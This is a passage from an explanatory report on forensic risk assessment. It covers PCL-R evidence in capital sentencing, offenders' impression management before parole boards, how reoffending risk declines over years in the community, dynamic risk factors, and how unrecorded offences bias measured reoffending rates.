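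They also cite a Canadian study of 36 offenders in which agreement was 0.82 and the researchers found no sign of bias towards either side. The researchers thought that the courts had probably appointed many of the experts. This suggests that court appointment might reduce bias, though the study did not compare court-appointed experts with hired ones.

### The dispute over death-penalty cases

Many of the psychologists who had studied these disagreements issued the 2020 statement with DeMatteo. They asked how well the PCL-R predicts serious violence in secure prisons, because a defendant spared the death penalty will usually spend the rest of his life in one. They concluded that the PCL-R "cannot and should not" be used to make this prediction in capital sentencing, and that the research amounts to "proof of absence" of a useful link between PCL-R scores and such violence.

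Their main evidence was a 2005 meta-analysis by Laura Guy, Edens and colleagues, which found a correlation of 0.17 between scores and physical violence in institutions. According to Edens, the link was even weaker in the five studies from American prisons, which covered more than 800 inmates.

Olver and colleagues replied that 0.17 is small but not zero. By their estimate, it means violent inmates score almost three points higher on average than the rest. That difference is about as large as the ordinary error in one assessor's score, so a jury can learn little about one man from it. They also argued that other tools predict violence in institutions no better, and that the statement's focus on "serious" violence left out hostage-taking, threats against officers' families and other dangerous acts. Some states, including Texas, also count danger to people outside prison, however unlikely release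 is.

The score is even less useful for predicting serious violence because such violence is rare. Olver and colleagues cite a study of 1,659 men convicted of homicide in Texas, 2.4% of whom caused a serious injury during an average of 22 months in prison. Suppose that the men who caused a serious injury had scored 0.58 standard deviations higher than the rest, the largest gap that Olver and colleagues derive from the 2005 result. A cut-off that flagged 15% of the other men would flag about 32% of this group. Only about 5% of all flagged men would seriously injure someone in that period, roughly double the 2.4% rate among all the men.

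DeMatteo and colleagues replied in *Death Is Different* (2020) that much of the new evidence was irrelevant because it concerned general misconduct or came from outside capital cases. Hare and colleagues responded that the statement had the same weakness, since its figures on agreement came largely from sexually-violent-predator cases and, to their knowledge, none of the studies in the 2005 meta-analysis involved prisoners on death row. They called for research in real capital cases and blamed misuse on the assessors, not the checklist.

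Hare's side is right that "proof of absence" overstates the evidence. But Edens knew of no published study showing that the PCL-R predicts violence by capital defendants or prisoners serving life, and that lack of evidence counts against using a PCL-R score to support an execution. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Hare receives royalties from the PCL-R and Hart helped develop the HCR-20.

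Schmid and colleagues cite a recent review of the psychopathy checklist that found small to medium effects for violence in institutions, between 0.28 and 0.54 standard deviations. Their own study in Mexico City supports using the checklist to manage prisoners, but it covered only three months in a medium-security prison. They also describe a study of 424 inmates in an American jail, in which total scores predicted violence among white and Black inmates but not among Latin Americans.

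### How jurors respond to the label

Thomas Barefoot's jury heard the word "sociopath" from psychiatrists who had never met him. A PCL-R score gives such a label a more scientific basis, but jurors may still think of notorious killers when they hear it. Researchers asked more than 400 people called for jury service in Dallas whom the word "psychopath" brought to mind. The most common answers were Charles Manson (20%), Jeffrey Dahmer (14%), Adolf Hitler (12%) and Ted Bundy (11%).

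Edens and colleagues tested the label's effect by giving mock jurors descriptions of a capital case that differed only in the defendant's diagnosis.

| Description of the defendant | Supported a death sentence |
|---|---|
| Psychopathic | 60% |
| No mental disorder | 38% |
| Psychotic | 30% |

A 2019 meta-analysis found that mock jurors punished defendants more severely after hearing evidence of psychopathy. According to Edens, the personality traits seem to influence jurors most. Assessors agree least on the items that measure these traits, and those items contribute least to predicting later crime.

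The psychopathy label does not always affect jurors' decisions. In one of Edens's experiments it had no effect on death verdicts, although many participants had misunderstood the sentencing instructions. In another, mock jurors who learned that a defendant was remorseless and manipulative considered him a psychopath regardless of the expert's diagnosis. Real jurors seem to react to the same traits. In interviews after capital trials, they described men they had sentenced to death as "cocky", "nonchalant" and "very unremorseful". Excluding PCL-R scores from court would therefore not stop jurors from judging a defendant's remorse for themselves.

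## Offenders who present themselves well to assessors

Parole boards and psychiatrists have to decide whether to believe someone who seems sorry. Mark's psychiatrist found his remorse convincing, but Mark could have made that impression in several ways. He might be pretending because he wants to go home, which psychologists call impression management. He might sincerely believe that he is a peaceful man who had bad luck, which is self-deception. Or he might just have good manners, so he turns up on time, listens and doesn't swear.

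Offenders may come across equally well in an interview for different reasons, and the implications differ. A man who lies to a psychiatrist may also lie to his probation officer about drinking. If he is deceiving himself, he may not notice when he is getting into trouble again. An assessor who sees good manners in a quiet office learns little about how the man behaves when he is drunk and feels mocked.

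### Psychopathic prisoners and parole

Psychologists worry most about impression management by people with psychopathic traits, because superficial charm and lying are among the traits the PCL-R measures. *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders* (Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson, 2009) reviewed the files of 310 men in Canadian federal prisons. Men with high PCL-R scores were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to win conditional release, despite their more extensive criminal histories. *Early release too easy for psychopaths* (Spears, 2010) reports that 90 of the men were classed as psychopathic, and that the ratio was 2.43 for sex offenders and 2.79 for other offenders.

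The size of this advantage depends on whether the ratio compares probabilities or odds. If 20% of the other prisoners won release, 2.5 times the probability would mean a 50% chance of release, while 2.5 times the odds would mean a 38% chance.

Men with high psychopathy scores also tend to do badly after release. *Investigation of the Criminal and Conditional Release Profiles of Canadian Federal Offenders* (Porter, Birt and Boer, 2001) compared 93 men who scored in the psychopathic range with 224 who scored lower. The high scorers failed on release significantly faster throughout adulthood. They also did worse on release as they got older, while the low scorers did better.

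Porter thinks psychopathic prisoners win release by giving a convincing performance, and not only at the hearing. He told Spears that parole boards also read reports from therapists and case managers, whom the prisoner may have charmed too. But the 2009 study used files, so the researchers did not see anyone being persuaded. If they counted whether a man had ever won release, the psychopathic men could have had more chances because their criminal careers were longer. The 2001 study also found no sign that high scorers got better at winning acquittals as they aged, an improvement one might expect if they were learning to manipulate the courts.

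Evidence from elsewhere does little to support the charm explanation. Among 207 sex offenders at the Bridgewater treatment centre in Massachusetts, men with high scores on the PCL-R's conduct items were more likely to be chosen for gradual release, which is as surprising as the Canadian result. But scores on the personality items, which include charm and lying, were unrelated overall to the board's decisions, and men who scored high on both sets of items were less likely to be released.

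Guy, Kusaj and colleagues (2014) studied 5,181 prisoners serving life sentences in California, 11% of whom won parole, in *Influence of the HCR-20, LS/CMI, and PCL-R on Decisions*. The board was far more likely to release prisoners whom psychologists had rated as relatively low risk. PCL-R scores had little influence on its decisions once the researchers accounted for two other tools. The study isn't a clean test of Porter's theory, because psychologists had assessed these prisoners for psychopathy before their hearings. The HCR-20's clinical and risk management ratings had the strongest association with the board's decisions, and a prisoner who makes a good impression can influence those ratings more than a list of past convictions.

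### Good behaviour in treatment

Prisoners can also make a good impression in therapy. The Warkworth Sexual Behaviour Clinic, in a medium-security prison in Ontario, gave men group therapy five days a week for five months. Staff rated how each man behaved and how much he had changed. Barbaree, Seto and Maric describe the first 250 men in *Sex Offender Characteristics, Response to Treatment, And Correctional Release Decisions*. By 1995, 132 of them had left prison on conditional release and 42 had failed, for example by relapsing or breaching a condition. Men with antisocial histories who had behaved badly in treatment were more likely to fail, so the staff's ratings seemed useful. But only 17 of the 202 men followed after leaving prison had committed a new violent or sexual offence, which was too few to analyse.

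Seto and Barbaree (1999), in *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and sex offender recidivism*, followed 283 sex offenders for an average of 32 months. They expected less reoffending among men who behaved well in treatment sessions, did good homework and seemed motivated. Instead, good behaviour was unrelated to failure on parole and was associated with more violent and sexual reoffending. Men who combined good behaviour with high psychopathy scores were almost four times as likely as the others to commit a new serious offence. The result was consistent with the fear that psychopathic men use therapy to learn what assessors want to hear.

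The earlier finding was not confirmed when better records were used. *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005) reports a longer follow-up of the same men, based on a national police database. Psychopathy scores still predicted serious reoffending, but behaviour in treatment did not, alone or in combination with psychopathy. The researchers ruled out the longer follow-up as the reason for the change, which arose because the fuller records had reduced the differences between the groups.

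Small numbers could explain such a reversal. If serious reoffending was about as common in 1999 as in the clinic's first count, only about 24 of the 283 men had seriously reoffended. Dividing those men by high or low psychopathy and good or bad behaviour leaves an average of about six per group, so a few missing convictions could create or hide a large difference.

Studies of other samples have not supported the 1999 finding. *Sex offenders' response to treatment and its association with recidivism* (Langton, Barbaree and colleagues, 2006) followed 418 men for an average of more than five years. Among men with PCL-R scores of at least 25, those who responded badly to treatment committed new sexual offences faster, the opposite of what the 1999 result would suggest. This difference disappeared when the researchers excluded men who had not finished the programme. *Recidivism and treatment behaviour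 among high-risk/high-need sexual offenders with psychopathic traits*, a 2020 thesis on 117 men, found no significant difference in general reoffending between psychopathic men who had behaved well in treatment and men with low psychopathy scores. With so few men, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Porter told Spears in 2010 that no treatment works for psychopathic offenders and that therapy may teach them to look rehabilitated. That was more than the research supported. D'Silva, Duggan and McCarthy, in *Does treatment really make psychopaths worse?*, found 24 studies on psychopathy and response to treatment. Only three had a suitable design, and none of those met the reviewers' standard. Abracen, Looman and Langton (2008), in *Treatment of Sexual Offenders with Psychopathic Traits*, concluded that most research contradicts the belief that psychopaths do not respond to treatment.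 A parole board therefore has no good reason to hold a man's cooperation in therapy against him, but his cooperation shouldn't reassure the board much either.

### Do interviews improve predictions?

A 1982 study by John Carroll and colleagues found that the Pennsylvania parole board almost always followed its interviewers' recommendations, so its decisions depended heavily on what the interviewers could learn by meeting a prisoner. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) lists this study among several large field studies in which unstructured interviews predicted poorly.

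Another of their examples is a medical school in Houston that in 1979 had to admit 50 students it had rejected largely because of their interviews. By the end of training and a further year of practice, these students had done as well as those the school had originally chosen.

Dana and colleagues then tested whether interviews can make predictions worse. In their first experiment, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and predicted that student's grades for one term. They knew the student's past grades, and the researchers told them these were the best statistical predictor. Most also predicted the grades of a student they had not met. In a second experiment, 64 students watched a recorded interview instead of conducting one. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual grades.

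| Basis of the prediction | Conducted an interview | Watched an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Past grades alone | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Students' predictions without an interview | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Students' predictions with an interview | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Conducting an interview halved the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Watching one made little difference, perhaps because predictions were already poor in that experiment. In the two experiments combined, interviews made predictions significantly less accurate. Dana and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which irrelevant details distract people from a good predictor they already have.

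In some of the interviews, the interviewee switched halfway through to answering yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in each question, which made the answers effectively random. The interviewers did not notice. They rated the usefulness of the information they had obtained at 3.31 out of 4, compared with 3.00 when the yes-or-no answers were honest, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers described the methods to 169 other students, 57% preferred a random interview to none.

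People can make a coherent story out of almost any answers. Dana and colleagues describe a job applicant who thought she had arrived five minutes early, while the panel thought she was 25 minutes late. One interviewer admired her composure but could equally have called it arrogance, and nobody asked the question that would have settled it.

The experiments concerned grades, not violence. They used untrained students as interviewers and only 15 sets of grades, and the interviewees had no reason to flatter anyone. For parole, Dana and colleagues' advice to stop using unstructured interviews for screening therefore goes further than their evidence. A hearing lets a prisoner correct mistakes in the file and may reveal a fact as important as Meehl's broken leg, but an interviewer's confidence that she has got to know Mark is not evidence that she has.

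### Displays of remorse

A prisoner's remorse is useful to a parole board only if the board can tell whether it is real and if real remorse makes reoffending less likely. There is little direct evidence from parole hearings on either point. Porter told Spears that people are bad at spotting liars, and that parole staff should be trained to detect fake emotions.

Better lie detection might not help much, because the PCL-R's affective facet, which includes lack of remorse, has been a poor predictor of violence. At Warkworth, therapy aimed at denial changed how far men denied or played down their offences on a questionnaire. But the clinic's psychological tests, including that questionnaire, predicted the main outcomes poorly. Whether a man accepts blame, even after therapy, may therefore be a poor guide to whether he will reoffend.

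Spiegel, in *Can A Test Really Tell Who's A Psychopath?*, describes Robert Dixon, who had spent 26 years in a California prison when a psychologist gave him the PCL-R before a parole hearing. Dixon expressed regret, but his test result suggested psychopathy. The test can't fully settle whether such regret is sincere, because its item on remorse partly records the assessor's own opinion of the prisoner's sincerity.

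### Why looking good can go with less reoffending

Psychologists also try to detect impression management with questionnaires that include unlikely claims of virtue, such as never swearing and always obeying the law. Someone who agrees with many of these claims is supposedly faking, so one might expect high scorers to be more dangerous than they appear.

Research has often found that offenders who present themselves well are at lower risk of reoffending. *An Investigation Into the Relationship Between Socially Desirable Responding and Offender Self-Report* (Mills and Kroner, 2005) summarises earlier findings that offenders with high impression management scores reported fewer antisocial attitudes, had lower risk ratings and reoffended less. In one group of 124 male offenders, these scores improved the prediction of violent reoffending because men with low scores were more likely to reoffend.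 Among 1,730 convicted sex offenders, those with high scores tended to be in lower risk groups.

One explanation is that impression management is a lasting personality trait rather than a tactic for the assessment. Someone who cares what a psychologist thinks may also care what his neighbours, employer and probation officer think, and behave accordingly. Another is that some people answer truthfully. A lifelong thief who admits that he often breaks the law scores lower for impression management than a man with one conviction who truthfully says he usually follows rules. People who are careful about appearances may also be better at avoiding arrest, in which case part of the difference is in their records rather than their behaviour.

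Assessors should not treat a high score on a measure of socially desirable responding as proof of hidden danger. Adjusting offenders' other answers for this tendency has not made those answers better predictors. In *Socially Desirable Responding and the Measurement of Violent and Criminal Risk*, Kroner, Mills and Morgan (2006) studied 76 men serving between two and six years and found that such responding did not undermine the men's reports of their own crimes.

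These findings may not apply fully to parole. The 124 men had volunteered for research, while a prisoner facing a parole board has a strong reason to slant his answers. Researchers who pooled studies of this kind found only small distortions overall, but advised caution about self-reported antisocial traits when people have something to gain. Changes in a man's answers are a particularly poor guide to risk. Palo Alto University's *Self-Reported anti-social attitudes may not be a valid indicator of risk* describes a questionnaire on criminal attitudes. Scores at a single point gave some indication of risk, but changes in scores during treatment did not reliably show whether the risk had changed.

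### What a prisoner can fake

Risk assessment tools differ in how much they depend on the person's own account. A Static-99R score is hard to fake because most of its items come from police and court records, whereas a patient can lower his COVR score by lying to the interviewer.

| Fact about the prisoner | Usual evidence | How he could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Age at release | Official documents | He can't |
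| Earlier convictions | Court records | By avoiding detection or pleading guilty to a lesser offence |
| Past relationships | Interview, sometimes checked with relatives | By lying, if nobody checks |
| Progress in treatment | Staff ratings | By cooperating |
| Remorse | Interview | By acting |

Even official records are incomplete, and some offences come to light only when a man admits them in a polygraph test. The larger problem is that prison files also contain other people's impressions of the prisoner, which look more objective once written down.

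The Warkworth report describes how staff gave each man a risk score based largely on his history, then revised it after treatment. Men who had behaved better, seemed to have changed more and made a better overall impression got lower revised scores. The overall impression also influenced how strictly staff recommended managing a man, even after the researchers accounted for his revised score. The score and the recommendation predicted whether the authorities would keep him in prison past his normal release date.

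The revised score still gave plenty of weight to a man's history, since his original score strongly influenced it. But a board that saw a reduced score and a favourable recommendation could easily have taken them for two independent signs of progress, when the same impression of him had contributed to both. A board can guard against this by asking for the score from before treatment and the specific behaviour that led staff to change it.

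## Fixed and changeable risk factors, and how risk falls with time

Nearly all the items in the VRAG and Static-99R are static factors, taken from old records. This makes a prisoner's score hard for him to fake, but also hard to improve. His age at first conviction is fixed, and his number of convictions can only rise.

A man who is scored on the VRAG at 25, after an assault, will get about the same total if he is scored again for that offence at 50, even if he has been sober and in steady work in between.

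Static-99R accounts for age only at release. A man released at 50 scores two points lower than he would have at 25, but a man released at 25 who goes 25 years without offending keeps his original score. Judged by score alone, the man who spent those years in prison would look safer. The score is a forecast from the day of release, so an assessor has to adjust it for the time since.

### How long until an old record stops mattering?

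Megan Kurlychek, Robert Brame and Shawn Bushway (2006) used police records on 13,160 males born in Philadelphia in 1958 to compare men who had an old arrest with men who had none. Sedgwick (2010), in *Overview of Selected Current Research on the Usefulness of Criminal Background Check*, gives some of their figures in a critique written for a trade association of data companies. Of the men arrested once at 18 and not again by 25, 7.2% were arrested in the next two years. Sedgwick says this was five and a half times the rate for men with no record, which would make that rate about 1.3%. The difference shrank over time but never quite disappeared. In a second cohort, born in 1942 in Racine, Wisconsin, Kurlychek, Brame and Bushway found little or no distinguishable difference after about seven years.

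Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, had more data. They started with over 88,000 people whose first adult arrest in New York State was in 1980, and selected those who were 16, 18 or 20 at the time. For each later year, they calculated the hazard, which is the share of people not yet rearrested who were arrested that year. The table shows how many years passed before the hazard fell to the arrest rate of all New Yorkers of the same age.

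| First arrest | At 16 | At 18 | At 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Burglary | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |

These times are probably too short. Blumstein and Nakamura divided the number of arrests by the population, which exaggerates how many people were arrested, because a New Yorker arrested five times in a year counted five times. They also missed arrests in other states. At the crossing point, the yearly chance of arrest was still about 10%, because "all New Yorkers" includes people who had offended recently.

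People who have never been arrested are a stricter comparison. The two curves came close but did not meet, even after 20 years, so employers must decide how much difference to tolerate. Blumstein and Nakamura use the example of a margin of five percentage points a year, which people first arrested at 18 reached after 4.8 years for a property crime and 8.0 years for a violent one. Sedgwick objects that five points may be a large multiple of the never-arrested group's risk, and the study's figures support him. That group's yearly risk was under 3% at every age, so an employer using this margin would accept someone with more than two and a half times that risk.

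Sedgwick infers from the curves that a first offender would need about 23 clean years to match the risk of someone with no record. But the two risks can still differ when both are small. Blumstein and Nakamura cite a follow-up of felons in Essex County, New Jersey, in which only 3.3% of those who had stayed out of trouble for ten years were reconvicted in the next ten. RAND's *Resetting the Record* (2024) calls the time since the last conviction the most reliable predictor of future behaviour. In *Resetting Recidivism Risk Prediction* (2022), Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues therefore want background checks to estimate a person's risk on the day of the check.

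The yearly arrest rate among people who have stayed free of arrest can fall over time even if no one changes. In a hypothetical group where half the men have a 20% chance of arrest every year for life and the other half have a 2% chance, 11% would be arrested in the first year. Among those still free of arrest, the yearly rate would be 6.8% after five years and 4.1% after ten, because most of the high-risk men would have been arrested and no longer counted. The forecast for a job applicant is the same whether he has reformed or was always low-risk, so an employer doesn't need to know which is true, but anyone studying why people stop offending does.

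### Sexual offenders

In 2014 Karl Hanson and colleagues combined 21 samples totalling 7,740 sexual offenders. Of the men with high Static-99R scores, 22% committed a new sexual offence within five years of release. Of those with equally high scores who had already gone ten years without a new sexual offence, 4.2% committed one in the next five years.

Hanson, Marquez Alcala and Prescott (2025), in *How Public Registries Obscure Sexual Recidivism Risk*, found a similar decline among the 45,145 people on Michigan's sex offender registry. Between 3% and 5% were convicted of a new sexual offence in their first five years in the community. Among those who were not, the rate was just over 2% over the next five years, just under 2% for years 10 to 15, and about 1% after that. After ten years, the risk had fallen to that of people released after a nonsexual crime, about 2% of whom commit a first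 sexual offence within five years. After 15 years, it was no higher than the lifetime risk for men in general, also about 2%.

Hanson and colleagues estimate that about half of the 35,106 registrants living in the community have already reached that last level. The estimate assumes that the registrants started with the same mix of Static-99R scores as other samples, and it uses equations that Hanson helped develop. The three researchers were expert witnesses for people suing over the registry. The observed decline doesn't depend on those equations, but it does assume that people with no new recorded offence didn't commit one.

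Michigan's registry tiers, which are based on offence and previous convictions, are a worse guide to risk than either Static-99R scores or elapsed time. In the lowest tier, 63% of people had above-average Static-99R scores, compared with 28% in the highest.

### Daniel after 5, 10 and 15 years

In 2018, Hanson and other colleagues published equations that combine a man's initial risk with his time in the community. A spreadsheet called the Time-Free Calculator now applies them. The assessor enters the man's initial risk, the number of years he has gone without a sexual offence, excluding time in prison, and whether he has been convicted of anything else. As a rule of thumb, risk halves with every five years a man spends in the community without offending.

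Daniel's case shows roughly how this works. He was released at 37 with a Static-99R score of 4. On the routine norms, 92 of every 1,000 men with his score commit a new sexual offence within 5 years, 139 within 10 and a projected 172 within 20. If Daniel reaches five years without a new sexual offence, he is one of the remaining 908 men, 80 of whom are projected to offend in the next 15 years, so his risk over that period is 8.8%. If he reaches ten years, his risk over the next ten is 33/861, or 3.8%. The table's figure for year 15 is based on the assumption, implied by the halving rule, that two-thirds of those last 33 men offend before then.

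| Years free of sexual offences | Daniel's age | Risk up to year 20, routine norms | Same, high-risk norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| 5 | 42 | 8.8% | 18.0% |
| 10 | 47 | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 52 | 1.3% | 2.4% |

On the routine norms, Daniel's risk falls below 2% after about 13 years, when he is 50, although his Static-99R score is still 4. The choice of norms changes his estimated risk by 15 percentage points on the day of his release, but by only about one point by year 15. A theft conviction during those years would slow the decline, and the calculator has a separate equation for that. The later rows are the least certain because they rest on a projection. The calculator sets the risk at zero after 20 years for convenience, although the true risk can't be exactly zero.

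Few American states allow years without offending to count. An Oregon court ruled in 2024 that officials classifying sex offenders had to assess their present risk, which meant considering the years they had spent without offending. The legislature changed the law in 2025, and under the parole board's new rules assessors must ignore those years. Some of the public would probably approve. An ordinary man's lifetime risk of committing a sexual offence is above 1%, yet Hanson and colleagues cite a study in which 54% of jurors thought a 1% chance of a new sexual offence was enough to justify detaining someone for life.

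### Whether newer assessments predict better

Time is a crude measure because it is the same for a man who is doing well and one who is about to relapse. Dynamic factors are supposed to show the difference. Lee, Babchishin and colleagues, in *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*, divide them into stable factors, such as poor impulse control, which change over months or years, and acute factors, such as losing a job, which can change in a day. For sexual offenders, supervising officers measure stable factors with the 13-item STABLE-2007 and acute factors with the seven-item ACUTE-2007. Scoring the STABLE usually takes an interview of 90 minutes or more, while the ACUTE adds five or ten minutes to a routine meeting.

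Dynamic factors improve the predictions made from a static score. Lee and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 21 studies, covering 6,955 people, in which adding STABLE-2007 to Static-99R significantly improved predictions of sexual, violent and general reoffending. But a single assessment at the start of supervision could produce that result. If the factors are dynamic, a new score should predict better than an old one.

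Reassessing changeable risk factors usually improves prediction. Lloyd, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *Reassessment Improves Prediction of Criminal Recidivism*, followed 3,421 people in New Zealand whose parole officers repeatedly updated a checklist of these factors, and found that the updates improved prediction. Lee and colleagues found the same for the STABLE and the ACUTE in two Canadian samples of 795 and 4,221 men, and more recent scores were more accurate. They recommend repeating the ACUTE at every meeting, or at least every 30 days.

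Lee and colleagues mention one exception, a study of adolescents by Viljoen, Gray and colleagues. Another comes from Iowa, where officers used the New Zealand checklist with 11,421 adults, and the adults' latest scores predicted no better than their first ones. The officers had recorded very little change, perhaps because they were not using the checklist as intended.

Some of the improvement elsewhere may also come from how researchers counted reoffending. In the smaller Canadian sample, they counted breaches of supervision, such as being with children against orders, as sexual reoffending. An officer who learns that a man has been seeing a family with children may both raise his score for access to victims and report the breach, so the score and the outcome would partly reflect the same event.

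### Factors that predict and factors that cause

A factor that changes over time and predicts violence may still be useless as a target for treatment. Suppose that Mark, once released, starts missing appointments with his probation officer. The number he misses changes from month to month and may well predict a new assault. But if he misses them because he is drinking, sending him reminders will improve his attendance without making anyone safer, while treating his drinking might reduce the risk. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to offer treatment to some men at random and compare how many in each group were later violent.

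Coid, Kallis and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Causal Risk Factors for Violence among Discharged Patients*, argue that the usual way of testing risk assessment tools hides the causes of violence. They followed 409 patients discharged into the community from medium-security hospitals in England and Wales. Using files and interviews with staff, researchers rated each patient on the third version of the HCR-20 and a list of 17 protective factors at discharge and after 6 and 12 months. About 14% of the patients were violent in the first six months and 12.5% in the second.

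The team then used ratings from one six-month period to predict violence in the next, as most studies do. They also compared ratings and violence within the same six months. An odds ratio above 1 means that patients with higher ratings were violent more often.

| Factor | Odds ratio, next six months | Odds ratio, same six months |
|---|---|---|
| Violent thoughts or intent | 1.58 | 6.98 |
| Instability | 1.82 | 5.41 |
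| Stress or poor coping | 1.65 | 8.35 |
| Symptoms of major mental disorder | 1.01 | 3.00 |
| Self-control | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Symptoms of mental disorder did not predict violence six months ahead, but patients were much more likely to be violent during periods when they had symptoms. Coid and colleagues conclude that clinicians who rely on the standard research could miss clear warning signs. They cite similar results for delusions of persecution, which did not predict violence over the following ten weeks but were linked to violence, through anger, within the same ten-week period.

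The second column is weaker evidence than Coid and colleagues take it to be. The raters knew about the violence when they judged the six months in which it happened, and a patient who has just punched a nurse will look unstable and short of self-control. Coid and colleagues admit that the self-control item partly reflects past violence. They also admit that the violence may have come first, and argue only that this is less plausible.

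The tools did not fail as completely as the paper suggests. The HCR-20's clinical items had an AUC of 0.67 for later violence. The protective factors had an AUC of 0.26, but a high score on them is supposed to mean less violence, so their AUC for predicting its absence was 0.74, as good as most tools achieve. Coid and colleagues do show that a rating of someone's mental state becomes out of date within months. They do not show that acting on a recent rating prevents violence, and the only randomised trial they knew of had found no reduction after staff used a tool of this kind.

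### Scoring attitudes and friends

Some widely used tools also give points for what people think and whom they know. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised has items for an "unfavorable attitude toward convention", "some criminal acquaintances" and a "criminal family/spouse". *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?* (Karp, 2023) argues that American courts should stop using such items because they correlate only weakly with reoffending, nobody has shown that they cause it, and adding them can make a tool less accurate.

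Karp's legal argument concerns the First Amendment, which protects speech and belief. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Dawson v. Delaware*, a court may not consider a defendant's abstract beliefs at sentencing unless they have some connection to the case. A general questionnaire about attitudes toward convention has no such connection, and calling it one factor among many doesn't fix this. Adding points to a person's risk score for a relative's crimes punishes that person for their family, which Karp thinks violates equal protection. The argument is weaker for friends' crimes, where Karp accepts that the Constitution probably gives little protection.

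The main defence comes from the risk-need-responsivity school, associated with the Canadian psychologists Don Andrews and James Bonta. It holds that services should give the most help to the people at highest risk, direct it at the changeable factors behind their offending, and deliver it in a way that suits them. Attitudes and companions rank high among those factors. On this view, a tool without them might rank people well enough but wouldn't show a probation officer what to try to change. The school can also cite French (2021), a meta-analysis of 263 studies and more than a million people, which supported tools based on theory, including those that score changeable needs.

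French's result concerns whole tools, so it can't show that the attitude items are worth including. Changes in questionnaire scores for criminal attitudes have also not reliably tracked changes in risk. Karp proposes that officers instead describe a person's needs in words and leave them out of the score. That would keep most of what the school wants from these items, and a judge could at least see what the defendant reportedly said.

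### Why people stop

Ageing is the oldest explanation for why risk falls with time. Statisticians have known since the 1830s that crime declines after early adulthood, even among men who were persistent offenders when young. Sexual offending falls more slowly than other crime, then drops sharply after 60. Age is only a marker for whatever changes with it, and Hanson and colleagues suggest declining health, weaker sexual motivation and fewer opportunities as reasons for the decline in sexual offending.

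Two other criminologists, Robert Sampson and John Laub, argued that a steady job or a good marriage gives a man something to lose and less time with his old friends. Blumstein and Nakamura count both among the powerful predictors of giving up crime. But men who are already calming down may also find it easier to stay employed or married, so the association alone doesn't show that work or marriage reduces crime. An American programme in the 1970s avoided that problem by offering subsidised jobs to people chosen at random. The sociologist Christopher Uggen found that the offer reduced crime among people aged 27 and over, but not among younger ones.

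A third account holds that people stop offending because they come to see themselves differently. The criminologist Shadd Maruna interviewed people in Liverpool who had given up crime and others who had not. Those who had stopped tended to say they had always been decent people underneath. They told these stories after they had stopped, so their new view of themselves could as easily be a result of giving up crime as a cause.

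The three explanations are compatible. Hanson's *Release from the sex offender label* reports that sexual offenders who adjust well in their first few years in the community reach the low-risk point sooner than others, which fits all three. Only 55% of the people on Michigan's registry had jobs, though many registrants are past retirement age. If work helps people stop offending, a public registry meant to reduce risk may prolong it by deterring employers.

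## Offences that are never recorded

In most follow-up studies, someone who keeps offending without getting caught looks the same as someone who has stopped. Unrecorded offences make the published reoffending rates too low, and they may affect whether experts or formulas seem more accurate.

### From the act to the conviction

If Mark assaults someone after his release, a study will usually count him as a reoffender only if the police hear of it and identify him. Many studies also require a conviction. Victim surveys measure how often the police hear of an offence. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports the results of the American government's annual survey of people aged 12 and over.

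| Type of violence | Police learned of it, 2023 survey | Police learned of it, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| All violence | 45% | 48% |

The 2024 figures come from half the usual sample, because the other half tested a new questionnaire. The estimates for rape and robbery changed so much in one year that neither year's figure is reliable on its own.

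According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 47% of reported violent crimes, either by an arrest or by "exceptional means", such as identifying a suspect who has died. The FBI's count excludes simple assault. Victims said the police learned of 60% of other violent crimes, so very roughly 29 in 100 such crimes lead to an arrest or its equivalent.

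Fewer cases lead to a charge in England and Wales. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) covers offences that police recorded in the year to March 2026. By the end of that year, 8.6% of offences of violence with injury had led to a charge or summons, compared with 61.5% of homicides and 3.4% of rapes. Police closed 41% of all violence cases because the victim did not support further action. Charge rates rise as slow investigations finish. For example, the previous year's rate for rape rose from 2.8% to 5.2% in 12 months.

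Prosecutors' figures look much better because they include only cases that reach a charging decision. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Number of rape suspects charged reaches 20-year high, new data reveals* reports charges in 79% of the rape cases in which prosecutors made a decision in 2025/26, or 5,628 cases. It also reports that 2,900 cases ended in a conviction. The Home Office figures imply that police recorded about 74,500 rapes that year.

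These totals don't all cover the same cases, since a rape case typically takes more than a year to reach a charge. *Criminal Justice System Statistics Quarterly* (2026) warns against even dividing convictions by prosecutions, because the two can fall in different years. But timing can't explain most of the gap between 2,900 and 74,500.

### What a recorded rate of 10% can mean

Suppose 100 men leave prison and courts convict ten of them of a new offence within five years. The number who reoffended depends on the chance that an offence leads to a conviction and on how many offences each reoffender commits. If each offence has a chance q of leading to a conviction and each reoffender commits n offences, a reoffender's chance of at least one conviction is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Dividing 10% by that chance gives the true reoffending rate.

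| Chance that an offence leads to a conviction | True rate, one offence each | Two offences each | Five offences each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 13% | 10.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 28% | 15% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% | 24% |

The same recorded rate is therefore consistent with almost no hidden reoffenders or with everyone in the group having reoffended. People who argue that the true rate must be many times the recorded one usually have the first column in mind. Someone who offends repeatedly has to avoid conviction every time to stay out of the figures. The table also assumes that every conviction is correct and that getting away with one offence doesn't make it easier to get away with the next.

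### Asking patients and the people who know them

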